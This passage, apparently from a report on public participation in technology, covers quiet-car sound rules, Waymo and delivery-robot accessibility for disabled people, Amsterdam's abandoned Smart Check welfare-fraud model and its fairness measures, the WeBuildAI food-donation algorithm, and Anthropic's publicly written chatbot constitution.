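| Pedestrian casualties per billion miles | 2014–2018 | 2019–2023 | Change |
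|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | 137.2 | 57.8 | −58% |
| Hybrids | 201.6 | 120.1 | −40% |
| Petrol and diesel cars | 73.6 | 58.9 | −20% |

If the rate for electric cars had fallen only as fast as the rate for petrol and diesel cars, it would have been about 110 in the later period, nearly twice the actual figure. Wadud concludes that the sound probably contributed, but warns that the early figures are volatile because there were so few electric cars. The electric rate dropped from 132 in 2018 to 84 in 2019, when the rule had applied for only half a year and only to new models, so something else must explain much of that drop, possibly automatic braking, which is more common in newer cars. Wadud suggests looking separately at low-speed crashes, since the sound should make a difference only there. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for the United States.

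Campaigners against noise objected from the start that the sound would undo decades of progress towards quieter streets. *Vehicle Motion Alarms* quotes Lawrence Rosenblum, the psychologist who ran listening experiments for the NFB, as saying that cars needed extra sound only in places such as car parks and driveways, but the American rule applies on every street. Petrol cars already make about this much sound, so the rule doesn't make streets louder than they were, but it does prevent some of the noise reduction that electric cars could have brought. NHTSA's estimate of $79 a car covers equipment and fuel but not the lost quiet.

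Carmakers have not fully accepted the rule either. In March 2026 their main American association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), listed it among standards that it said burden companies without measurably improving safety. But it asked for the rule to be amended rather than repealed, with changes including better test methods and more freedom to vary the sounds. One of its complaints lends some support to the NFB's old argument about pitch. NHTSA had required the sound to rise in volume rather than pitch as speed increases, and the association objects that the volume calculation can include frequencies that contain only background noise.

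### What blind passengers gained from driverless taxis

For many blind people, the main attraction of a driverless taxi is that it has no driver to turn them away. Taxis must by law accept guide dogs, but Olivia Norman told a hearing in Washington, DC, in July 2026 that about half of her Uber and Lyft drivers refused hers. *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that she was one of several blind people at the hearing, where others spoke in favour of a bill to allow driverless taxis in the city from 2028. Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind said "I experienced freedom" of her first ride, in Phoenix.

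But a human driver can also call out to a blind passenger, guide her to the door and explain why the car has stopped. Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has consulted disability groups about how to replace this help. When it announced the Waymo Accessibility Network, Waymo (2022) quoted the NFB's president, Mark Riccobono, who hoped the partnership would lead to "a truly accessible driverless experience".

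According to Waymo's *Accessibility features*, passengers can make the car honk so they can find it, ask it to pick them up on their side of the street, and choose how much it tells them during the ride. Deaf passengers need that information in writing. The National Council on Independent Living (NCIL), which works with local centres run by disabled people, mentions text and audio features in English, Spanish and Chinese, and plans public forums, focus groups and usability tests with Waymo.

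The deployed system has therefore changed, and blind passengers describe benefits, though some of these come from having no driver. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of the features Waymo would have added anyway. A honk costs almost nothing and may win customers, so the accessible design was probably also the more profitable one. In such cases a company mainly needs information, and a partnership is a good way to get it. But the groups can't insist on anything that would lose the company money.

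### Wheelchair users still need a human driver

Someone who can fold a wheelchair and move to a car seat may be able to use an ordinary Waymo, but Kelsey Brickl, whose powered wheelchair weighs 388 pounds (176 kilograms), can't ride in a conventional car (Girnus, 2026, *As Waymo expands fleet, some wheelchair users will be left at curb*). Waymo offers such passengers a wheelchair-accessible vehicle, but a person drives it, according to Waymo's *Wheelchair-accessible vehicles*. To do without the driver, Waymo would need an automatic ramp and a way to secure the chair to the floor, since many passengers can't do this themselves.

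In August 2026 Nevada's transport regulator allowed Waymo to deploy 1,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas, and Brickl filed an emergency petition days later. Nevada law requires driverless-taxi companies to provide accessible vehicles on request. But according to Streetsblog USA's *Waymo's Nevada Rollout Violates Accessibility Law, Disability Activist Claims* (2026), most companies rely on human-driven services such as Uber and Lyft to provide them. Brickl, who owns shares in Waymo's parent company, fears that disabled passengers, who already have few options, will have even fewer if driverless cars take over.

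In March 2026, San Diego's accessibility advisory board called for at least 10 percent of the driverless taxi fleet to be wheelchair-accessible from launch, at all hours, with waits comparable to those for other cars (City of San Diego, *Equitable and Accessible Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego*, 2026). But in California the state, not the city, licenses driverless taxis, and its Public Utilities Commission reviews each company's passenger safety plan. When Waymo sought approval in January 2026 to carry passengers in a new van, the Ojai, anyone could file a protest, which amounts to consultation (Waymo, *Advice Letter 0004*, 2026).

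Waymo opened the Ojai to all its riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). In October it opened its San Diego service to everyone, and in *From the road* (2026) it presents this as an expansion of accessible transport. The company does not appear to have published how many wheelchair-accessible vehicles it runs, how many rides they give or how long passengers wait for them, so outsiders can't check whether it meets the board's targets.

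Even if 10 percent of a fleet were accessible, wheelchair users might wait longer than other passengers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 900 ordinary cars and 100 accessible ones, and a tenth of each are free at any moment. That leaves 90 free cars for an ordinary passenger and 10 for a wheelchair user. If the cars are scattered at random, the nearest accessible one will on average be three times as far away, because the distance varies inversely with the square root of the number of free cars. To make the waits equal, the company would have to keep about 90 of its 100 accessible cars free.

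If each of those idle accessible cars costs $50,000 a year and each ordinary car gives 20 rides a day, spreading the cost over all the ordinary rides would add about 76 cents to each fare. That is not a large sum, but some of the passengers paying it would be blind or poor. A company could avoid running a separate fleet by making every car accessible, but designing such a car would take time, and blind passengers would lose out if cities made everyone wait for it.

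This conflict has already split disability advocates in Washington, according to NOTUS's *D.C.'s Disabled Residents Have Dismal Transit Options. Would Waymo Help?*. Some fear that the city will let driverless taxis in without any accessibility requirements. Services with human drivers also fall short. Kelly Mack, who orders wheelchair-accessible rides from Uber and Lyft, expects most drivers to cancel. In London, where driverless taxi trials have approval, some disabled people would prefer that the effort go into accessible public transport, as Giles (2026) reports in *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*.

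Disabled people also meet these cars as pedestrians. Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* demands that the cars reliably recognise wheelchair users on crossings.

### A robot on the kerb ramp

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a powered wheelchair, was crossing a busy four-lane street towards a kerb ramp where a Starship Technologies delivery robot was standing. According to her account, carried by the National Center on Disability and Journalism, the robot did not move as the walk signal ended, and she was still in the road when the traffic light turned green. She forced her chair up the kerb beside the ramp, which was painful and could have left her stuck halfway.

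Stopping is usually safe for a robot, but a robot that stops on a kerb ramp becomes a hazard. Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer, had a similar encounter while out with her guide dog. She expected the robot to detect a pedestrian and roll away, but it stayed where it was (Girma, 2020). A sighted person who can walk would step around it, so a designer who tested the robot only with such people might never notice the problem.

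Ackerman described the incident on Twitter that afternoon, and the university paused the robot trial the same day, according to The Pitt News' *Pitt pauses testing of Starship robots due to safety concerns* (2019). The robots returned that Friday, as Martines reported in *Food delivery robots return to Pitt campus*. Starship adjusted its software before tests resumed, and full service began in January 2020, according to Axios' *Sidewalk robots get legal rights as "pedestrians"*.

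Starship told TribLIVE that it worked with many community organisations, including disabled people, so that everyone would feel comfortable with its robots. It did not answer questions about how many complaints it had received over blocked pavements or how it assessed them. As well as Ackerman, the robots had affected Alisa Grishman, the founder of a local access group, who had sat behind one on a kerb ramp while the lights changed three times. She and another wheelchair user, Heather Tomko, urged companies to involve disabled people during development instead of afterwards, according to Government Technology's *Access Concerns Take Robots Off Oakland, Pa., Sidewalks* (2019).

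The university's pause did not apply elsewhere. In November 2020 Pennsylvania passed a law that classed delivery robots as pedestrians and allowed models of up to 550 pounds onto pavements, far heavier than Starship's cooler-sized robots. Similar conflicts have continued with other companies' robots. In September 2025 a video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter until the two collided. Later that year, Chicago residents petitioned the city to suspend its trial of pavement robots.

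### Law, partnership and public complaint

| | Law: quiet cars | Partnership: Waymo | Public complaint: Pittsburgh robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seven years to the act, nearly 17 to full compliance | A few years, with work continuing | A pause within hours, and a return the same week |
| Binding force | Applies to every maker of the cars it covers | Waymo decides what to build | Lasted only as long as the university's pause |
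| Change to the machine | New hybrid and electric cars make a sound | App and sound features, but no wheelchair boarding without a human driver | Starship adjusted its software |
| Evidence that people fared better | Lower British casualty rates, with other possible causes | Passengers' accounts | No published measurements |

Public complaint worked fastest because the university could stop the trial at once and had its reputation to consider. It also depended on luck, since Ackerman was a student there and her post attracted attention. Grishman had met the same problem earlier that month, but the trial had continued. The NFB, as an organisation, could keep working through seven years of lobbying and six more of rule-making, which few individuals could do.

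The engineers also helped the NFB to frame its demand, press coverage made the problem known, and the carmakers' support helped to get the act through Congress. Waymo's partners have less bargaining power on wheelchair access as long as regulators let the company start a service without it.

A law on accessible taxis is not enough if a company can meet it with a slow or unreliable substitute. The quiet-car standard is strong partly because a laboratory can measure decibels. Regulators could measure wheelchair users' waiting times just as precisely, because the app already records when a passenger requests a car and when it arrives. They could make it a condition of the permit that wheelchair users wait about as long as other passengers, whether or not the accessible car has a human driver, and they could publish the figures.

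## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model and the council that opposed it

Amsterdam consulted the people a new system would affect and measured how it treated them. Between 2019 and 2023 the city developed Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. The Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop. The city carried on and abandoned the model only after a live trial went badly.

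### Why the city wanted a fair model

In Amsterdam a caseworker reads every application for social assistance and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. An investigation may delay payments. More than half find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, told the reporters that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

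Earlier Dutch attempts to find fraud with software had gone badly. The national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that Rotterdam's model used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, to rank every welfare recipient in the city. Amsterdam had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

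The city hoped Smart Check would let it investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection, since people must repay money they receive in error.

### Fifteen inputs and a score

Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality. It also tried to avoid proxies, inputs such as a postcode that can indirectly reveal someone's ethnic background.

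The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each input, so an official can see what raised a score. It labelled an application worth investigating if the score was above 0.56, the threshold given in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. One employee then checked whether the label was right, another investigated and a third decided on the benefit, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

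The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged some groups more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. The past investigations also differed from the applications the model would later score. More than half of the people investigated had needed it, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

The city assessed the project's effects on privacy and human rights, and its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved. The city also had an early warning from a researcher who worked there until October 2020. According to *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, published by the Dutch statistics office (CBS), the researcher found that formulas for making algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises" and depend heavily on the original data.

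### Objecting to a design and objecting to a purpose

City staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in late 2021. The council had up to 15 members, and its role was consultation, the most common degree of voice. After two more meetings it advised the city in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". openresearch.amsterdam, a website where the city publishes research, lists three concerns:

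- using age and certain other characteristics as signs of fraud was discriminatory;
- processing so much personal data to catch a small percentage of irregular applications was disproportionate;
- the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

The complaint about age concerned the system's design, and the city addressed it by removing age and other variables that might lead to discrimination. Changing the inputs could not resolve the complaint about proportionality, because that was an objection to the system's purpose. The city had to persuade the council, abandon the project or overrule the council. It took "additional care" with personal data and went ahead.

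The council based its case on an estimate that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the model would score 970 honest people in every 1,000 applicants to help find the other 30. The city could fairly answer that caseworkers already read every application, and that a better first screening would spare some honest applicants a home visit. But an applicant can argue with a caseworker more easily than with a score. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that such a system would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls".

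Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right, but the city could have answered the argument about proportionality with figures. The complaint about democratic control also proved sound, since elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start it.

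### Four measures of fairness

In 2022 the city tried the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. It wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 percent more often than Dutch people, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

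Whether these figures make the model unfair depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the first version.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | What share of the flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does the model wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
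| False positive rate | What share of people with nothing to investigate does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |

City officials chose the false positive share, because they wanted each group to bear an equal burden of needless investigations. The measures are linked:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate

The model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.3% of those flags were wrong, so it wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants. To lower this to the Dutch figure of 13.7% while still flagging 53% of non-Dutch applicants, the city would have to reduce the share of wrong flags in that group to 26%. The share for Dutch applicants would still be 40%, so a flag would be less reliable evidence against a Dutch person. If two groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, no imperfect model can be equal on all four measures. Someone has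 to decide which inequality matters most, and that is as much a political question as a technical one.

### Reweighting the old files

To correct the bias, the city used reweighting, which makes some past cases count more than others in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the files cover 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the other 60 Western applicants as 0.83, the Western rate becomes 50 percent. Swapping the two weights brings the non-Western rate down to 50 percent too. Because the rates are now equal, an input that only indicates nationality doesn't improve the predictions of a model trained on these files.

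On the test data, this almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. The model still wrongly flagged men more often than women, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants had grown.

Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that a model could be fair to migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias is hard to find because the groups shrink with each added characteristic. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 combinations, so the nearly 1,600 applications in the live pilot would average about 50 per combination.

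### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot ran between April and August 2023. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had and that its flags were correct about as often as theirs. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others.

| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
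| Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
| Sex wrongly flagged more often | Women | Men | Women |

The reporters also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. Leaving gender out of the model's inputs did not protect people from unequal treatment.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The reporters instead found more flags with the same success rate, which means more false positives. Their account is easier to check because they published their figures and method. But Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so city officials ran the reporters' tests. The city could not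 exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it sounds. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports states in its methodology that the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot. If so, the caseworkers' figures come from an earlier period, with different applicants.

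"Inconclusive" may well be the right word for the evidence on bias. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 applicants, 44 of 800 women and 36 of 800 men. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22 percent more often than men, but 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly more than 40 percent of the time. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias if the model had wrongly flagged several hundred people.

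Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, a result of training the model on files where most people had needed investigating. Raising the threshold would have fixed that. Nobody has established why the bias reversed, but the applicants may have changed. In an invented example, a model flags everyone with three or more addresses on file, and each group has 1,000 applicants.

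| | Group A, past data | Group B, past data | Group A, in use | Group B, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 100 | 180 | 100 |
| Needed investigating | 50 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 50 | 120 | 50 |
| False positive share | 5% | 5% | 12% | 5% |

On past data, the model is perfectly fair by the city's measure. Then rents rise, and many honest people in group A have to move home repeatedly. The model applies the same rule, but now wrongly flags group A more than twice as often as group B.

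### Whether measurement or politics ended it

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The team had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. In April 2024, the elected city council agreed to end the project.

The city appears to have stopped because of measurement rather than the Participation Council's advice. The council had told it to stop 20 months earlier, but it did so only once it had results from real applications. Without a bias test, the city might have relied on the experts' approvals and kept a model that worked no better than its staff.

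But the results alone did not settle the matter, since de Koning's team saw them and still wanted to continue. In early November, de Zwart had called for the project to end. The results mattered because Groot Wassink, an elected politician, expected to answer for them. He later told councillors that he would have found a heavily biased model hard to justify, and that other parties would have "rightly criticized" him.

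Council members had also predicted the problem. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the risk of discrimination was one of the reasons they had opposed the pilot. Their prediction was good, though the pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch people. Many critics of such systems had expected the errors to fall on migrants. Even an unbiased model would not have answered the objection to the pilot's purpose, because it would still have scored about 970 honest people for every 30 dishonest ones.

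Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, makes the best argument against celebrating the decision to stop, which is that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet replied that the council had always called the old system discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and with its distrust of recipients.

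By the three checks, the council changed a requirement when the city dropped age as a factor, and the model used in the pilot met the new requirement. There is no sign that applicants fared better as a result.

### A veto or a trial with a stopping rule

With a veto, the council could have ended Smart Check in March 2022. That would have saved part of the money and spared some applicants a needless investigation in 2023, though caseworkers would also have investigated some people needlessly without Smart Check.

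A veto would also have had drawbacks for welfare applicants. It would have blocked a good model as well as a bad one, and a good model could have helped the women whom caseworkers wrongly singled out. The council would still have had no veto over the caseworkers. The city discovered the caseworkers' bias only because it needed a benchmark for the model, although it could have tested them without building a model.

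A trial produces evidence, but it puts people at risk while it runs. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, points out that "you can only really determine discrimination once it has already occurred". The city reduced that risk in its earlier test because the experts' reinvestigations had no consequences for applicants. It could have tested the reweighted model on new applications in the same way.

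A trial also needs a stopping rule that it can pass or fail. Groot Wassink required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, which no trial can do. Even testing a looser rule would have required far more data. If the model wrongly flags about 5 percent of applicants, the city would need around 15,000 applications for a four-in-five chance of detecting a 22 percent gap between women and men. The pilot had about a tenth of that, and would still have fallen short after another year.

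A better rule would have set three terms before the trial began: the largest acceptable gap, the success rate the model had to beat and the number of applications. The Participation Council could reasonably have shared the decision on those terms, since its members know what a needless investigation does to a family. Elected councillors, who answer to taxpayers as well as recipients, were the right people to decide whether the city should score applicants at all. They should have debated that in 2022, with the Participation Council's advice to hand. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, complained that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified.

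### What the city has done since

Bodaar told the reporters in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants. It still uses algorithms elsewhere in the welfare system. According to the Algorithm Register, one retrieves recipients' income data so they don't have to fill in a paper declaration. De Zwart has also suggested one that would look for people who are entitled to assistance but haven't applied, and neither algorithm has the purpose the council objected to.

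The elected city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, three months before the final vote on Smart Check. The decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation which found that the arrangement was not working properly. It does not mention Smart Check. For the next year, the city had no such standing body and instead consulted organisations that represent welfare recipients.

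Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) set up a successor council with six to twelve members. The city executive must give it information in good time and expressly weigh its advice, but may ignore advice that arrives late. The executive also chose the first members and appoints the chair. Former members of the old council cannot join. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also means that nobody on the new council will have attended the Smart Check meetings as a member. The new council is still only consulted, though the city's duties towards it are somewhat clearer.

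The city now presents Smart Check as an example of "valuable input" from citizens in its advice to staff on involving residents in AI. openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* also describes a newer panel, set up in 2024 for a project to recognise objects in street images. Its members take part throughout research and development, so they can object to the project's purpose before the city has a finished model to defend.

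The city has been slower to deal with bias among its caseworkers. In a 2024 draft letter to councillors, *Afdoening motie*, Gemeente Amsterdam promises lower fines and less emphasis on checking applicants. It also lists safeguards against bias, including optional training and a second person who reviews every decision on an application. But the bias the city had measured was in an earlier step, the choice of whom to investigate. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

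## Experiments and reviews that compare many systems

Nobody can know how Smart Check would have turned out if Amsterdam had never consulted its Participation Council. The same is true of Axon's cameras and the hotels' cleaning apps. Researchers can get closer to an answer by building one system with outsiders' input and another without it, or by looking for patterns across many projects. A few experiments have tried the first approach, but none makes exactly that comparison.

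### A food charity whose algorithm takes votes

412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, collects surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers drive it to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Staff dispatchers choose which organisation gets each donation, and one dispatcher may handle more than 100 donations on a busy day. They tended to pick organisations they had dealt with recently, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more evenly. But many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending more food to poor neighbourhoods could mean longer drives.

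Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe how they spent a year letting the people involved settle this trade-off. The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six from donors and six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together). In the first session, each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. The descriptions covered eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these choices, the software estimated how much each factor mattered to that person:

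score of a recipient = b₁ × travel time + b₂ × poverty rate + …

A participant who dislikes long drives would have a negative b₁. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that many participants in the same project compared as many as 100 pairs, and that their models then predicted roughly 90 percent of their choices.

Participants could also write their own scoring rule and decide whether it or the learned model represented them better. Ten of the 15 who reached this step kept the learned model. The director of a shelter preferred his own rule, although it matched only 76 percent of his choices and the learned model matched 90 percent. He thought a policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. One of the charity's staff found that her written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her choices between pairs favoured short journeys.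 She kept the learned model because it was closer to how the work is done. It is hard to say which of the two was her real view, and anyone who turns people's values into numbers will have this problem.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count. If there are three recipients, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. The models did not count equally. Nearly all participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and on average they gave staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent.

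In an invented example, a donation could go to a youth club two miles away in a comfortable area, a food pantry five miles away in a poorer one, or a shelter nine miles away in the poorest. For simplicity, everyone within a group agrees.

| Group | Votes | First choice (2 points) | Second choice (1 point) | Last choice (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Youth club | Pantry | Shelter |
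| Recipient organisations | 24 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |
| Volunteers | 19 | Pantry | Shelter | Youth club |
| Donors | 11 | Shelter | Pantry | Youth club |

The pantry gets 46 + 24 + (2 × 19) + 11 = 119 points, the youth club 92 and the shelter 89. The pantry wins although only the volunteers put it first, because nobody put it last. If only first choices counted, the youth club would win. If each of the 23 participants had one equal vote, the shelter would win with 34 points to the pantry's 29, because the staff's large share of the vote belongs to only three people. As with the grocery chain's delivery robot, the result depends on the voting rule. The charity also still makes the final decision, since a dispatcher picks one of the twelve highest-ranked recipients.

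The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
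| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm sent food to more organisations and to poorer areas, and the drives got slightly shorter. But this experiment compares an algorithm with human dispatchers, so it can't show what participation contributed. Choosing recipients at random gave an even more equal distribution, with a Gini index of 32, so almost any rule that didn't rely on a dispatcher's memory would have spread the food more evenly. The poverty figures are better evidence that the participants' priorities mattered, because a random choice would not have favoured poor areas. To isolate the effect of participation, the charity could alternate weekly between the participants' algorithm and one whose weights its managers set alone.

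The shorter distances may also be partly due to the simulation, which allowed for opening hours and types of food but not for problems a real dispatcher might find, such as a full fridge at a pantry. The team had not yet put the algorithm into service when it published these results, so the results don't settle the second and third checks. The researchers did not give a vote to the people who eat the food, because most knew nothing about how the deliveries worked and the charity had no contact details for them. They relied on staff at the pantries and shelters to speak for these people.

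The clearest benefit of taking part was what participants learned about each other's views. The charity's staff had assumed that volunteers wanted short drives above all, but some volunteers' models gave the recipients' needs as much weight as travel time. One staff member realised that she mostly heard from volunteers who complained. The staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether to favour large or mid-sized organisations. *WeBuildAI* reports that taking part made eight participants more sympathetic to the charity, but one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

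Lee has since tried a similar method with employees. In *Participatory Algorithmic Management for Worker Well-Being*, Lee, Nigam and colleagues asked 25 shift workers to build models of the shifts they prefer and of the rules they think a manager should use to assign shifts. The researchers had learned in earlier interviews that workers in larger workplaces often couldn't tell the person who made the schedule what they wanted. They want scheduling software to treat these preferences as a goal alongside cost, but the study tested only the tool for collecting them. An employer could still decide how much weight to give the workers' models, and a union would probably want to bargain over that weight. Engineers have also suggested Borda voting for AI systems that combine models from many contributors, though *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) stresses that the researchers centrally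 controlled the systems it tested.

### A constitution written by the public

A better-controlled experiment compared two versions of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The AI company Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles such as "choose the response that is least harmful". During training, the model compares possible answers and learns to favour those that fit the principles. Anthropic's staff had compiled the standard list from sources including the UN's declaration of human rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write a second list.

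The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, leaving out people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and proposed 1,127 statements. The researchers then removed or merged duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that a constitution could not make a chatbot do, such as reporting crimes, which left 275 statements.

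To choose among them, the researchers first used the voting patterns to sort participants into two groups with similar opinions. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. If 90 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B support a statement, 70 percent of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support. The researchers chose that cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution.

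*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sees the exercise as a step towards more democratic AI but warns that it is "a kind of rule by the majority". That isn't quite right, because the scoring rule stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. But the rule doesn't protect a minority scattered across both groups. If one participant in a hundred is blind, a statement that every blind participant rejects could still score 0.98. The high cut-off also excludes anything people seriously disagree about. The resulting constitution has no rule for choosing between its principles when they conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such choices to the model.

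About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the chatbot accessible to disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than bad. The researchers then trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same.

| Test | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
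| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The bias test consists of questions that a model can answer only by falling back on a stereotype, for instance about age or disability. The public's model relied on stereotypes less often, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility. The last two rows use the Elo scale from chess, on which a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of comparisons, so raters found the standard model very slightly more harmless. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model declined to answer.

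This is good evidence that a public process can change a model without making it less capable, but weaker evidence that the public writes better principles than a company's staff. The comparison involves only one constitution of each kind, and a different group of employees who cared about impartiality might have reduced bias just as much. Training several models on constitutions from different public groups and different groups of staff would show how much the results depend on who writes the constitution. The tests also didn't measure whether either model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such models follow a particular principle.

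The researchers made many choices that could have affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, set the cut-off, merged similar ideas and reworded each statement as an instruction. They tried to limit their own influence, for example by having several people merge the statements independently. They also published the data, so others can redo the selection with different choices.

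### What companies have done with public input since

When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from the public exercise. That meets the first two of the three checks on a small scale. Nobody has published evidence on whether the principle has made disabled people who use Claude better off.

In 2025 OpenAI tried something similar, surveying more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and comparing their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. In August it reported that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. This was consultation, because OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on. Broad agreement also offers limited reassurance, because a company learns most from people who object,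 and an average can hide a small group's serious complaint.

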